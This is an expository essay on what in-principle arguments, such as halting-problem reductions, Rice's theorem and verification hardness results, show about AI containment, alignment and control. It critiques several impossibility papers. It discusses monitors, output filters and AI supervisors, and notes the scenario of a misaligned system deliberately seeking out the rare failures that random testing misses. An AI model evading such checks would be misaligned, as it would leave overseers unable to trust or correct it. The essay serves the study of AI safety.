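# How much in-principle arguments show in debates about AI risk and safety

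## What an in-principle argument is and how it counts as evidence

An in-principle argument is an argument about what could or could not be the case that sets aside some practical limits, such as time, cost or the methods people have today. The phrase has a settled use in the theory of computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* (2004) defines a computable problem as one that a computing device can solve in principle, however long it takes. Debates about artificial intelligence (AI) use the phrase more loosely. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) concludes that containing a machine far more intelligent than any human "is, in principle, impossible". In 2024, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues announced a proof that creating AI with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". *Barriers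 to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) quotes that claim and disputes it. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge list of if-then reflexes, with no drive to pursue goals more consistently, and writes, "I expect you could build a system like this".

These claims differ a good deal as evidence. Alfonseca and colleagues had a theorem about all computer programs and added an assumption about superintelligence. Van Rooij and colleagues also had a theorem, about learning from data of almost any kind, but Guerzhoy objects that nobody has shown human behaviour to be that hard to learn. Grace offered an expectation without a proof. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) says people disagree sharply over whether AI could end humanity because they differ in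 how readily they accept toy models and heuristic arguments. If this is even partly right, it matters what each sort of argument can establish.

### Kinds of in-principle argument

A possibility proof establishes that at least one thing of a certain kind can exist. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, give an example. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, and Melo and colleagues treat it as a condition on a system's outputs given its inputs. Starting from a finite stock of operations already proved to be aligned, they argue, one can assemble a whole set of systems that are provably aligned too. How capable such systems would be, and whether anyone will build them, are further matters. (Merely being able to picture a thing is weaker still than proving that it can exist.)

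An impossibility theorem is a proof that nothing meets a stated set of conditions. Like any theorem, it holds without exception wherever its assumptions do. Most such theorems in computing descend from Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, which showed that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose that some checker could. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and does the opposite of the checker's answer, looping for ever if the answer is that it stops and stopping if the answer is that it runs for ever. The checker is wrong about that program, so no perfect checker exists. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem undecidable when no algorithm gives the right answer to every instance in finite time.

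A reduction extends the result to other problems by proving that solving one problem would also solve another, so the first is at least as hard as the second. Alfonseca and colleagues started with an arbitrary program and input, and constructed a longer program that runs the original and then performs an action that harms people. The longer program does harm exactly when the original stops, so a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem and therefore cannot exist. Rice's theorem of 1953 extends this impossibility to every property of the function a program computes, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets out in a paragraph, also uses a combined program that runs an arbitrary program first and computes a function with the property only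 if that arbitrary program stops.

A worst-case counterexample is a single input or situation, often designed for the purpose, on which a method fails. The worst case is the hardest input that the assumptions allow, and it may look nothing like a typical one. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) compared the two kinds of input for gatekeepers that must judge whether a small program will perform a forbidden operation within a fixed number of steps. For each of eight gatekeepers, Pérez-Acle generated a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. The gatekeeper that simulated the program for the whole allotted time was always right. The other seven took shortcuts, and each failed on the program designed against it at every time limit. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of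 which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the programs whose status could be settled, a test run of 128 steps caught every unsafe one. Random strings of instructions are a poor model of what an AI system would write, so this second result doesn't show that such a test would keep an AI system safe. Together, the results illustrate how a method can be certain to fail on an input designed to defeat it, yet almost never fail on random ones.

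Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems require, draw the same distinction. They usually count an algorithm as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n², and as inefficient if it grows like 2ⁿ. The class NP contains the problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check efficiently, much as anyone can see whether a jigsaw is finished. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give, by reduction, an efficient method for every problem in NP. Nobody knows whether such methods exist, but Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, reported that essentially all complexity theorists proceed as if they do not. This is a hardness assumption, an unproved but widely used claim that nobody can solve a problem faster than some bound.

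"Hard" in this sense refers to the worst case. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with the computer game Tetris. Theorists proved certain questions about the game hard by translating logic problems into sequences of blocks designed to be hard. The proof doesn't show how well a person or a program can do on the random sequences that players meet. Guerzhoy makes a related point about satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. It is NP-hard in general, but a particular formula may be easy to solve, and formulas built from two-term clauses always are.

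Other arguments describe a construction that would work given unlimited computing power. Aaronson takes an example from a letter that Kurt Gödel wrote to John von Neumann in 1956. To find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols, a computer can check all 2ⁿ strings of that length. The method is correct, but for n = 1,000 the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search ends. Such a construction shows that the obstacle is the amount of computation rather than logic, but it gives no reason to think that less computation could be enough.

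The last kind is the conjecture, a statement put forward without a proof. Mathematical conjectures have exact wording. A single exception would refute Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Pérez-Acle's test program checked the even numbers up to 2,000,004 and found no exception, but the conjecture remains open. Informal conjectures often lack exact wording as well as a proof. Examples are Grace's remark about the tidying machine and Steve Omohundro's 2008 suggestion that superintelligent machines with goals might have an incentive to gather power. According to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post about simple mathematical models of step-by-step choice (Markov decision processes, or MDPs), Omohundro's suggestion "bears out in toy models". This gives it some support, but how much depends on how closely real systems resemble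 those models.

### "Some", "most", "all" and "no general procedure"

What an in-principle argument shows depends heavily on words such as "some" and "all". One example is enough to prove a claim about some systems, and one exception is enough to refute a claim about all of them. The phrase "no general procedure" is easier to misread. No general procedure decides the halting problem, which means that every procedure fails on at least one program. It does not mean that there is one program on which every procedure fails. For any single program, either the procedure that always answers "stops" or the one that always answers "runs for ever" is right, and the difficulty is knowing which. Many programs are also easy to judge. For example, a program that contains no forbidden instruction, and has no way of acquiring one, will never carry one out.

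So the two results of Melo and colleagues are compatible. No procedure can sort every AI model into aligned and unaligned, but some models are provably aligned. The undecidability is a problem for an inspector who must judge any model that arrives, but an engineer who can choose what to build needs only some systems that are both provably safe and good enough for the job, and the theorem does not rule those out.

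"Most" has no meaning until someone fixes a way of counting, and the choice can decide the answer. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) proved that one fast algorithm can decide whether a program halts for almost all programs on a common version of the Turing machine, Turing's idealised computer. In this version, a head moves along a tape that has a left end but no right end. A randomly chosen program with many internal states moves the head left and right as if by coin-flips. As programs get larger, the probability that the head runs off the left end before the program repeats a state approaches one, so watching a program for a few steps almost always shows whether it halts. Almost all programs halt if running off the end counts as halting, and almost none do if it doesn't. The argument fails if the tape is endless in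 both directions. Hamkins and Miasnikov warn that statements about what happens "almost everywhere" can depend heavily on details of the formalism that otherwise do not matter. An argument that most possible AI systems would behave in some way has the same problem, since nothing in nature fixes how to count possible AI systems.

### Validity, premises and relevance

It helps to ask separately whether an in-principle argument's conclusion follows from its premises, whether those premises are true of real systems, and whether the conclusion is relevant to the decision someone has to make.

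The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is valid, since its reduction from the halting problem is sound. To apply the result to superintelligence, they openly make a separate assumption that the machine's program can simulate any other program, that the state of the world includes every input such programs could take, and that the machine has at least one explicit operation that harms people. This is a bridging premise, a further and usually unproved step that connects a formal result to real systems. Needing one is not a flaw in itself. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that applying complexity theory to brains also requires one, namely that no physical system on a human scale has an exponentially large speed advantage over a Turing machine. Physics supports that premise, with quantum mechanics as the only likely source of exceptions. Other bridging premises have much less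 support, and a valid proof does not make them more likely to be true.

Relevance is easy to overlook because an argument's conclusion can be true without answering the question at issue. Pérez-Acle notes that the theorems about gatekeepers give no probability of harm, though a company deciding whether to release a system would want to know that probability. Grace makes a similar complaint about arguments that nobody can align AI perfectly. Human values already differ from one another, so some divergence is probably tolerable, and the question is whether designers can get close enough. Nielsen, who is much more worried about catastrophe than Grace's objections would warrant, warns against confusing control over a superintelligent system with safety from it, because people who keep full control might use its power destructively. On that view, a proof that control is possible would not remove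 the main danger.

### How far a possibility proof should move a belief

An argument can pass all these tests and still be weak evidence. Its strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain risk from AI is serious, and then learns of a possibility proof, such as a demonstration that a harmful system of the relevant type can exist. If the risk is serious, the probability that such a proof would be found was perhaps 0.95. If the risk is not serious, the probability was still perhaps 0.80, because it is relatively easy to show that something can exist and clever people were trying to. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds times this ratio, so odds of 1 to 1 become 1.19 to 1, and the person's belief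 rises from 50% to about 54%. An experimental result with a probability of 0.95 if the risk is serious and 0.10 if it is not would have raised it to about 90%.

Under the same numbers, failing to find the proof would have been stronger evidence than finding it. Failure has a probability of 0.05 if the risk is serious and 0.20 if it is not, so it would have lowered the belief from 50% to 20%. Possibility proofs also add up slowly. Five independent proofs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would raise the belief from 50% to about 70%, but proofs on one topic tend to share assumptions, and then the later ones add little.

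People can learn something new from a proof because they don't already know every consequence of what they believe. Turing, in a passage that Aaronson quotes, called it a fallacy to suppose that all the consequences of a fact come to mind along with the fact. The ratio therefore applies to learning that a theorem has been proved. For a reasoner who already knew every consequence of their beliefs, the theorem would have probability one whether or not any risk was serious, so the proof would not be evidence about the risk.

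### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

All of this took the proof for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked how to treat an argument that may contain a flaw nobody has noticed. Let X be the event in question, such as a catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

An expert's report supplies only P(X | A), the probability of event X given that the report's own reasoning, A, holds. A decision-maker wants P(X), the probability of the event whether or not that reasoning holds.

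Suppose an argument, if sound, rules X out completely, so that P(X | A) = 0. A reader judges the argument 90% likely to be sound, and would put X at 20% if it is not. The formula gives 0 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so X still has a 2% probability. With the same two judgements, an argument that X is certain would leave X at 92% rather than 100%.

When the estimated risk is very small, the correction can be much larger than the estimate itself. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one in a thousand that the catastrophe happens given a flaw, the overall probability is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of that comes from the second term of the formula, which no refinement of the report's own calculation can reduce. *Judicial Review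 of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would cause a black-hole disaster. Physics may well justify that figure within the model, but using it as the overall probability would require near-certainty, to forty decimal places, that nobody had made a mistake.

The chance of a flaw is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also describe a safety analysis for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, which used about thirty steps to put the chance of one kind of disaster at no more than two in a billion per year. The collider had been running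 for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the analysis relied on the Earth's survival so far without accounting for the fact that nobody would be around to observe its destruction. The corrected bound happened to be lower.

Ord and colleagues look for weaknesses in an argument by dividing its soundness into three factors: whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model adequately represents the case, and whether the calculations are correct. This division is useful for mathematical arguments about AI because they can be much stronger on one factor than on another. For example, a computer-checked proof makes a calculation error very unlikely but doesn't make the model, and therefore the bridging premise, any less doubtful.

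A second argument helps if it can succeed where the first fails. Suppose two independent arguments against X are each 90% likely to be sound, and X would still have a 20% probability if both failed. Both fail only 1% of the time, so adding the second argument lowers the probability of X from 2% to 0.2%. Physicists combined arguments in this way when assessing the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any which did not evaporate would be unlikely to lose their electric charge as a dangerous scenario requires, and that long-lived stars would not have survived if such objects grew fast enough to threaten the Earth. Two impossibility proofs that rest on the same idealised model of a machine are not independent, because an error in the model would undermine both.

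The 20% in these examples is the least certain number, and Ord and colleagues concede that nobody can estimate such a quantity accurately. In response to this sort of worry, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers routinely use imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, and have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. Rough values are often enough. If the reader of the single 90% argument had said 10% or 40% instead of 20%, the probability of X would have been 1% or 4%, and for a large enough harm any of these figures would justify the same precautions.

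## Arguments that safe superintelligence is impossible

The best-known proof in this debate is by Alfonseca and colleagues, who argued from the halting problem that nobody could contain a superintelligent machine. It circulated from 2016 and drew wide press coverage when a journal published it in January 2021. The mathematics is sound, so what the proof shows depends on how it defines "contain" and on what a superintelligence would have to be like.

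### What the halting argument proves

Alfonseca and colleagues split containment into two functions, Harm and Control. Harm takes a program R and an input D representing the state of the world, and determines whether running R on D will harm humans. Control blocks the run if Harm returns yes and allows it if Harm returns no. Control is easy to write once Harm exists, so the proof concerns Harm.

The proof that Harm cannot exist uses the reduction from the halting problem outlined above. A program called HaltHarm runs an arbitrary Turing machine T on an input I and then calls a harmful operation. Running T does no harm in itself, because a Turing machine has no contact with the outside world. HaltHarm therefore causes harm only if T halts, so a correct output from Harm would reveal whether T halts.

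The theorem rules out a procedure that predicts before the run, for every program and input and without error in either direction, whether harm will follow. Weaker safeguards are still possible. A cautious checker that refuses every program it can't show to be harmless never lets a harmful one through, though it also blocks some harmless ones. At the extreme it blocks everything, and Alfonseca and colleagues point out that sealing a machine off completely would mean giving up its benefits. In practice it matters how many useful programs a good cautious checker would have to refuse, which can't be derived from the theorem. A monitor could also watch the program as it runs and block the harmful operation when HaltHarm calls it, without knowing in advance whether T would halt. Real harm doesn't come as a single labelled operation and may be very hard to recognise, but that difficulty doesn't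 come from the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues draw a milder practical conclusion than their title suggests. They write that, in the best case, people would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when judging whether a machine is harmful. Most safety engineers would be very happy with a rate that low, but the proof does not show whether anyone can achieve it for a capable AI system.

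The paper also uses Rice's theorem to show that no general procedure can decide whether a program displays superintelligence, so people may not know when such a machine has arrived. The theorem covers only what a program computes. A question about the program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, is decidable, as Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Engineers use this fact by restricting the form of their code in ways that ensure good behaviour. For instance, a program without loops or recursion always halts.

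Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. Formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that software meets a specification, works for restricted classes of programs, and they mention train scheduling as a use. They think such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless, because a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty or climate change must take the whole state of the world as input and be able to run any program. This is how they defend the argument's bridging premise, which critics then attacked.

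The following month, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge, published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply accepts the theorem but denies that this result makes safety work pointless, because engineers check particular programs rather than all of them. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, people have verified that an operating system meets its specification, although no method verifies every program. On the added assumption, CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

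The reply needs refining, because narrowing the question from all programs to a single one isn't enough. HaltHarm is itself a single program, and no procedure can tell, for every input, whether it will do harm. The engineer is better off because the engineer asks instead whether any input would make the program do harm. For HaltHarm the answer is clearly yes, since it does harm when given any machine T that halts, and the right response is not to build it.

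CSER also tests the argument by putting a known case into its premises to see whether it would "prove" something false. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, so people meet the condition that the argument places on a superintelligence. Yet nobody concludes that human conduct is unpredictable in principle, because people choose which calculations to carry out and have reasons for choosing them. The proof requires an agent to let its harmful acts depend on the outcome of an arbitrary program, which is a much stronger condition than being able to run any program.

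None of this shows that anyone can verify an advanced AI system. CSER acknowledges this, and counts complex programs with unintended consequences as a great potential source of risk. The operating system is also a weaker precedent than it looks, because programmers wrote its code in a form suited to proof, whereas a modern neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training.

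### Building systems that someone can check

Melo and colleagues went further than CSER by describing how to build a system with a guarantee. They assume that every input has at least one acceptable output, and that there is a computable judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. An ordinary neural network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, so in principle one could run it on every possible input and apply the judge to each result. Inputs of L bits would require 2ᴸ tests, which at L = 300 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

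Their less demanding method is a filter. The system runs the network and passes the output to the judge. If the judge approves, the system releases the output; otherwise it releases a stock output that the judge is known to accept. Every released output is therefore acceptable by construction, and nobody has to understand the network or predict its behaviour.

The guarantee requires the judge to run every time, which takes computing power, and the stock outputs make the system less accurate. The network must also halt, or else the judge never receives anything to assess, and this requirement makes it less capable than a machine that can carry on. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might never stop, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent, which calls a model repeatedly in a loop, also needs a limit on the loop. Melo and colleagues suggest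 that a system should always reach one of a small number of final states, perhaps 32, which specialists could examine one by one.

The largest gap in the guarantee is the definition of the judge, which Melo and colleagues openly call the main practical difficulty. Building a judge that could determine whether releasing a drug design or a piece of software would be good for people would already require solving much of the alignment problem. The guarantee also covers only one output at a time, and Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites work showing that individually safe answers can combine to reveal harmful information. This is also a problem for the more general recipe of Melo and colleagues, which assembles systems from parts that have a property and preserve it. The recipe works for halting because a finite stack of layers that each finish will also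 finish, but there is no general reason to expect harmlessness to carry over from the parts to the whole.

The result is therefore secure but weak as a possibility proof. A machine that gives the stock output to every input is provably aligned but does nothing useful. A possibility proof would have to require a minimum level of capability to bear on superintelligence, and this one does not.

Gumbau Mezquita objects to the construction on different grounds. Checking one fixed finite machine is possible in principle, though it sometimes takes an impractical amount of computation. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure, so no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite hardware configurations. This is correct, but it matters only to someone who needs a certificate for every configuration at once,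 which an engineer installing a filter on a known machine does not. Gumbau Mezquita demands more on the grounds that a system that rewrites itself might turn into any configuration, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### The impossibility papers of 2025 and 2026

The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists more than forty results and marks which of them have proofs. The marking is useful because the results have similar names but very different evidence behind them. Rice's theorem and Arrow's theorem on voting have proofs. The claim that an advanced AI's decisions are unexplainable has no proof, and the arguments for it treat an explanation as a mathematical proof. Yampolskiy's own claim that humanity cannot control a superior intelligence is proved only "under degenerate conditions", where orders refer to themselves paradoxically.

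Brcic and Yampolskiy test that last claim by applying its proof to agents other than AI. They acknowledge that the same proof would show that nobody can control any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, by explicit orders, and that no such agent can control itself. Since people do control themselves and one another well enough for many purposes, the proof must concern a much stricter kind of control than people need. The survey concludes more generally that results like Turing's and Gödel's rule out 100% guarantees. Those results don't establish how far short of 100% we must fall, and a shortfall of one in a trillion would be consistent with every theorem in the table.

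Several later papers tried to close such gaps. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argued that two independent barriers prevent anyone from certifying alignment over an unlimited range of inputs. Agarwal asks for a verifier that is sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (it is efficient in the complexity theorist's sense), and concludes that a verifier can have any two of these properties but not all three.

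The "semantic" barrier comes from established results. Verifying even simple properties is NP-hard for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem shows that the problem is undecidable. Agarwal points out, as many writers in this debate do not, that deployed language models with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision are not Turing machines, so only the NP-hardness result applies to them. An agent that gives such a model unlimited external storage may be a different case. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not show that the networks people build are hard to verify.

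The "statistical" barrier is that a verifier can test only finitely many inputs, and two systems can agree on all of them while differing elsewhere. Agarwal illustrates this with classifiers that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 whenever it exceeds a threshold θ. A classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. No test outside the interval from 0.04 to 0.06 can distinguish a classifier with θ = 0.04 from one with θ = 0.06. This limits a verifier that can only submit inputs and observe outputs. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, so it can read θ and determine in one step whether the classifier is aligned, satisfying all three properties at once.

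The same objection applies to larger networks. If NP-hard problems had efficient solutions, a verifier with access to the weights could settle many properties over a whole bounded region without testing inputs one at a time, yet Agarwal claims that the statistical barrier would still stand. Agarwal's own experiment used a method of this kind, interval bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on a network's output directly from its weights. The network had two inputs and 32 hidden units, and was supposed to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. The method certified regions of up to 49% of the square, which contain infinitely many points, and failed at 64% and above. The failure more likely reflects the looseness of the method than the theorem, which Agarwal takes it to confirm. The 32 hidden units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, the network is linear on each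 piece, and a computer could check all of them exactly in well under a second.

The statistical barrier does hold for a regulator or customer who can only query a model. It supports Agarwal's sensible recommendation that any safety claim should specify which inputs it covers and what chance of error remains.

Gumbau Mezquita (June 2026) considers systems that modify themselves, modelled as a fixed rule that turns each version of a program into the next. The main new theorem covers rules that turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and under which a program that never produces any output stays unsafe. For such a rule, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next step preserves its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "keeps its safety status under the rule", and it appears to be correct. Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm, told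 that the current version is safe, can decide whether the next one will be, and that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can be given lasting certification.

A small example shows that this conclusion doesn't follow. Call a program safe if it halts on every input and never outputs 0. Suppose the modification rule first runs the current version on input 0. If the answer is 1, the next version outputs 0 on every input. If it is anything else, the next version gives the old version's answers plus one. This rule meets the theorem's conditions, since it makes some safe programs unsafe. But anyone who knows that the current version is safe can find out whether the next one will be by running the current version on input 0 and checking whether the answer is 1. For example, a program that always outputs 2 becomes one that always outputs 3, then 4, and so on. Its behaviour changes with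 every modification, but a one-line induction proves that it always stays safe.

This error is common. The undecidability comes from programs about which nothing is known, including ones that never halt, and it disappears when a designer starts from a program already known to be safe. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by a second AI only moves the problem to the supervisor, because a supervisor able to audit a general system must be just as general. But the supervised system could supply a proof of its own safety, and checking a proof takes far less ability than finding one.

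Hector Zenil of King's College London and colleagues drew a different lesson from the same mathematics. According to ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible*, their 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus* reduces predicting an AI agent's behaviour to the halting problem, and concludes that perfect alignment is impossible for any system complex enough to count as general intelligence. They propose a population of AI agents with deliberately different aims that keep one another in check, instead of one aligned system.

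The step from prediction to alignment is doubtful. Nobody can predict the next move of a strong chess program without running it, but its programmers can prove that the move will be legal. Alignment may likewise need only a proof that behaviour stays within certain limits. The theorem also doesn't support the remedy, because a group of interacting agents is itself a computation, and the halting problem limits predictions about the group just as it limits predictions about one agent. Zenil and colleagues supported the proposal with ten staged debates between language models on topics such as euthanasia. The commercial models' opinions stayed stable, while the open models, some of which were assigned to argue the contrary view, produced more than 12 distinct clusters of opinion. This variety of opinion isn't evidence that varied populations do less harm.

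### Two papers that claim to close off the whole field

The most sweeping claims come from two 2025 papers by Jasper Yao. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) presents five "pillars of impossibility" and a supposed logical paradox. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for a task, but that a complete set of safety examples would require exactly such a list. This argument looks weak when applied to another task. Nobody can list the rules for recognising a cat, yet people label photographs of cats correctly, and networks trained on those photographs learn to recognise cats rather well. The argument may count against perfection, but it doesn't show that good performance is impossible.

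The "geometric" pillar is a theorem that the safe settings of a ReLU network's weights have measure zero. A set of measure zero has no volume, as a line has no area, so a random choice of weights would land in it with probability zero. Yao defines a safety margin for each network and counts the network as safe if the margin is at least some limit ε. Yao begins the proof by noting, correctly, that the margin changes continuously with the weights, then asserts that arbitrarily small changes to the weights can push any safe network's margin below ε.

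Those two statements contradict each other. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and a network has a margin of 0.2. By continuity, any sufficiently small change to the weights keeps the margin above 0.1. All networks close enough to this one are therefore also safe, and together they fill a region with positive volume. The proof works only for networks whose margin is exactly at the limit. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen policies (0.372%) met the safety threshold. If safe policies had measure zero, the expected number would have been zero.

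Much of the paper depends on this theorem. Yao uses it to argue that training will almost never reach a safe network, that a search for one would need about 2 to the power of a million attempts, and that no finite amount of data could teach safety. Without the theorem, these conclusions rest only on assumptions that safe systems are rare.

The "computational" pillar is better, and its proof is a valid, standard reduction. Yao proves that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as confirming that a logical formula is true under every assignment of true and false to its variables. The proof builds a policy that behaves unsafely on exactly the assignments that make the formula false. With m variables there are 2ᵐ inputs, so a single failure gives an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ, and the hardness holds for any tolerance smaller than that.

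Yao then claims that, for any sufficiently complex system, the theorem covers the tolerance society will demand of powerful systems, which is one failure in a billion. In fact it covers that tolerance only when the input is shorter than 30 bits, because 2⁻³⁰ is slightly less than one in a billion. At 29 bits there are only about 537 million inputs, and a computer can test them all. For longer inputs, however long, about three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, assuming that the inputs met in use resemble the random ones. Yao objects that a capable misaligned system would seek out the rare failures. This is a serious objection to random testing, but it is a claim about how AI systems will behave, and the theorem does not establish it.

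Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, went further and declared several research programmes eliminated or self-defeating, including interpretability (the study of networks' internal workings), debate between AI systems, automated verification, and the use of AI for alignment research. The argument starts from the universal approximation theorem, which states that for any continuous function on a bounded region, some neural network approximates it as closely as one likes. Yao argues that most functions are full of points where a tiny change in input causes a drastic change in output. Yao concludes that because networks can approximate such functions, any useful network must contain such points.

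Yao confuses what a class of networks can represent with what each network in the class does. Polynomials can also approximate every continuous function on an interval, including wildly oscillating ones, but the polynomial 2x + 1 does not oscillate. Yao's calculations for ReLU networks have a related fault, since they count every place where the slope of the output changes as a catastrophe, even though the output doesn't jump there. They give a maximum safe size of 0.000028 parameters, so even a network with one parameter would be unsafe, which is good evidence that this definition of catastrophe has nothing to do with safety. The paper's verdicts on research programmes all rest on the argument that each programme needs a universal approximator and every universal approximator is catastrophic, so they give no reason to abandon any of the programmes.

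Großmann (November 2026) uses this literature more carefully. Großmann argues that alignment has no clear definition, that nobody can solve it in general, and that solving it would not be enough, because well-behaved systems can still cause harm when they interact with one another and with institutions. Großmann supports the second claim by citing Alfonseca and colleagues, Agarwal, and the first of Yao's papers, using only Yao's coNP result and not the geometric one. Großmann concedes that these are general worst-case results, which do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

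Großmann defends worst-case analysis by arguing that a general guarantee has to hold in rare and difficult cases. That is right, so the theorems are good evidence against any promise of a universal certificate. They are weaker evidence for the title's claim that alignment is not solvable, since a developer might align a particular system without having a method that works for all systems. Großmann also overstates the result of Alfonseca and colleagues by presenting it as a limit on judging actions at runtime. Their theorem concerns predictions about whole programs, and a monitor that judges actions one at a time faces the halting problem only if an action starts another arbitrary program.

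The stronger part of Großmann's case is about scale. Even a tiny failure rate produces many failures in a system that people use millions of times, and copying or competition between systems may spread them. This argument depends on how often real systems fail and how bad the failures are, rather than on a theorem. People can measure the frequency of failures and, to some extent, their severity.

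### Informal claims on both sides

Many participants in these debates argue without theorems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment research, wrote in 2022 that a long list of expected failures concerned what people were on course to get wrong in practice, not what is impossible in principle. Others say outright that alignment is possible in principle. Yampolskiy complained in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable.

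Yampolskiy's complaint is fair if "solvable" means something substantial. In a weak sense the problem is trivially solvable, as the machine with one stock answer shows. A more substantial claim would be that some system could reach a specified level of capability and meet a specified standard of safety for a specified length of time. People who say the problem is solvable rarely specify these things. They usually mean only that no known law of nature forbids a safe superintelligence, which is true but is little evidence about whether anyone will manage to build one.

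Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry have argued that safe control of general AI may be provably impossible, just as thermodynamics rules out perpetual motion machines. Ellen compares researchers who keep proposing alignment methods to the inventors who kept designing such machines, and asks for money to investigate whether a solution exists before people spend more looking for one. Ellen and Landry define general AI as machinery that can maintain and replace all of its own parts. To stay aligned, the machinery must detect its effects on the world, model them, compare them with its values and correct any errors. They argue that each step is incomplete because the physical side effects of the components far outnumber the signals any control system can process.

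The argument then turns to selection. The components vary, and some variants happen to have side effects that help maintain and reproduce them. Those variants become more common, regardless of the system's overall goals. Hardware can tolerate conditions that would kill living things, and manufacturing it requires such conditions, so the environment gradually drifts out of the range in which people can survive. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

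Ellen clearly identifies the crux as whether the control that is possible exceeds the control that is necessary, but the argument includes no estimate of either. It shows at most that control is incomplete, and incomplete control is often enough. A thermostat tracks almost none of the molecules in a room and still keeps the room warm. Ellen replies that temperature is an easy case because it can be measured, while the machinery would depend on innumerable conditions that nobody measures. That may be so, but then the argument is no longer close to a proof, because it rests on an empirical claim about which conditions matter to human survival and how fast they would drift.

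One critic replied that an aligned and dominant AI would notice the danger and design successors with such good error correction that almost nothing would go wrong before the end of the universe. Ellen answered that insisting on this doesn't make it true, and that knowing how to correct flipped bits is little help in correcting errors in goals or in effects on the world. Ellen is right, because error-correcting codes have exact guarantees against exactly specified kinds of noise, and the critic specified none. Landry and Ellen haven't specified any either. To make their argument testable, they would need to specify a population of self-repairing components, a rate of variation and a strength of correction, and then show whether selection overcomes the correction. Biologists study models of this sort, so the task doesn't look hopeless.

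Participants in another online discussion asked whether an impossibility proof would change anything. One expected any such proof to resemble the halting theorem, so that aligned systems might exist but nobody could identify them. Another answered, much like CSER, that developers need only one aligned system, not a test that works for every system. To rule out safe AI, a theorem would have to show that no aligned system can be proven aligned. That is a far stronger result than Turing's, and this participant knew of no problem for which such a result holds.

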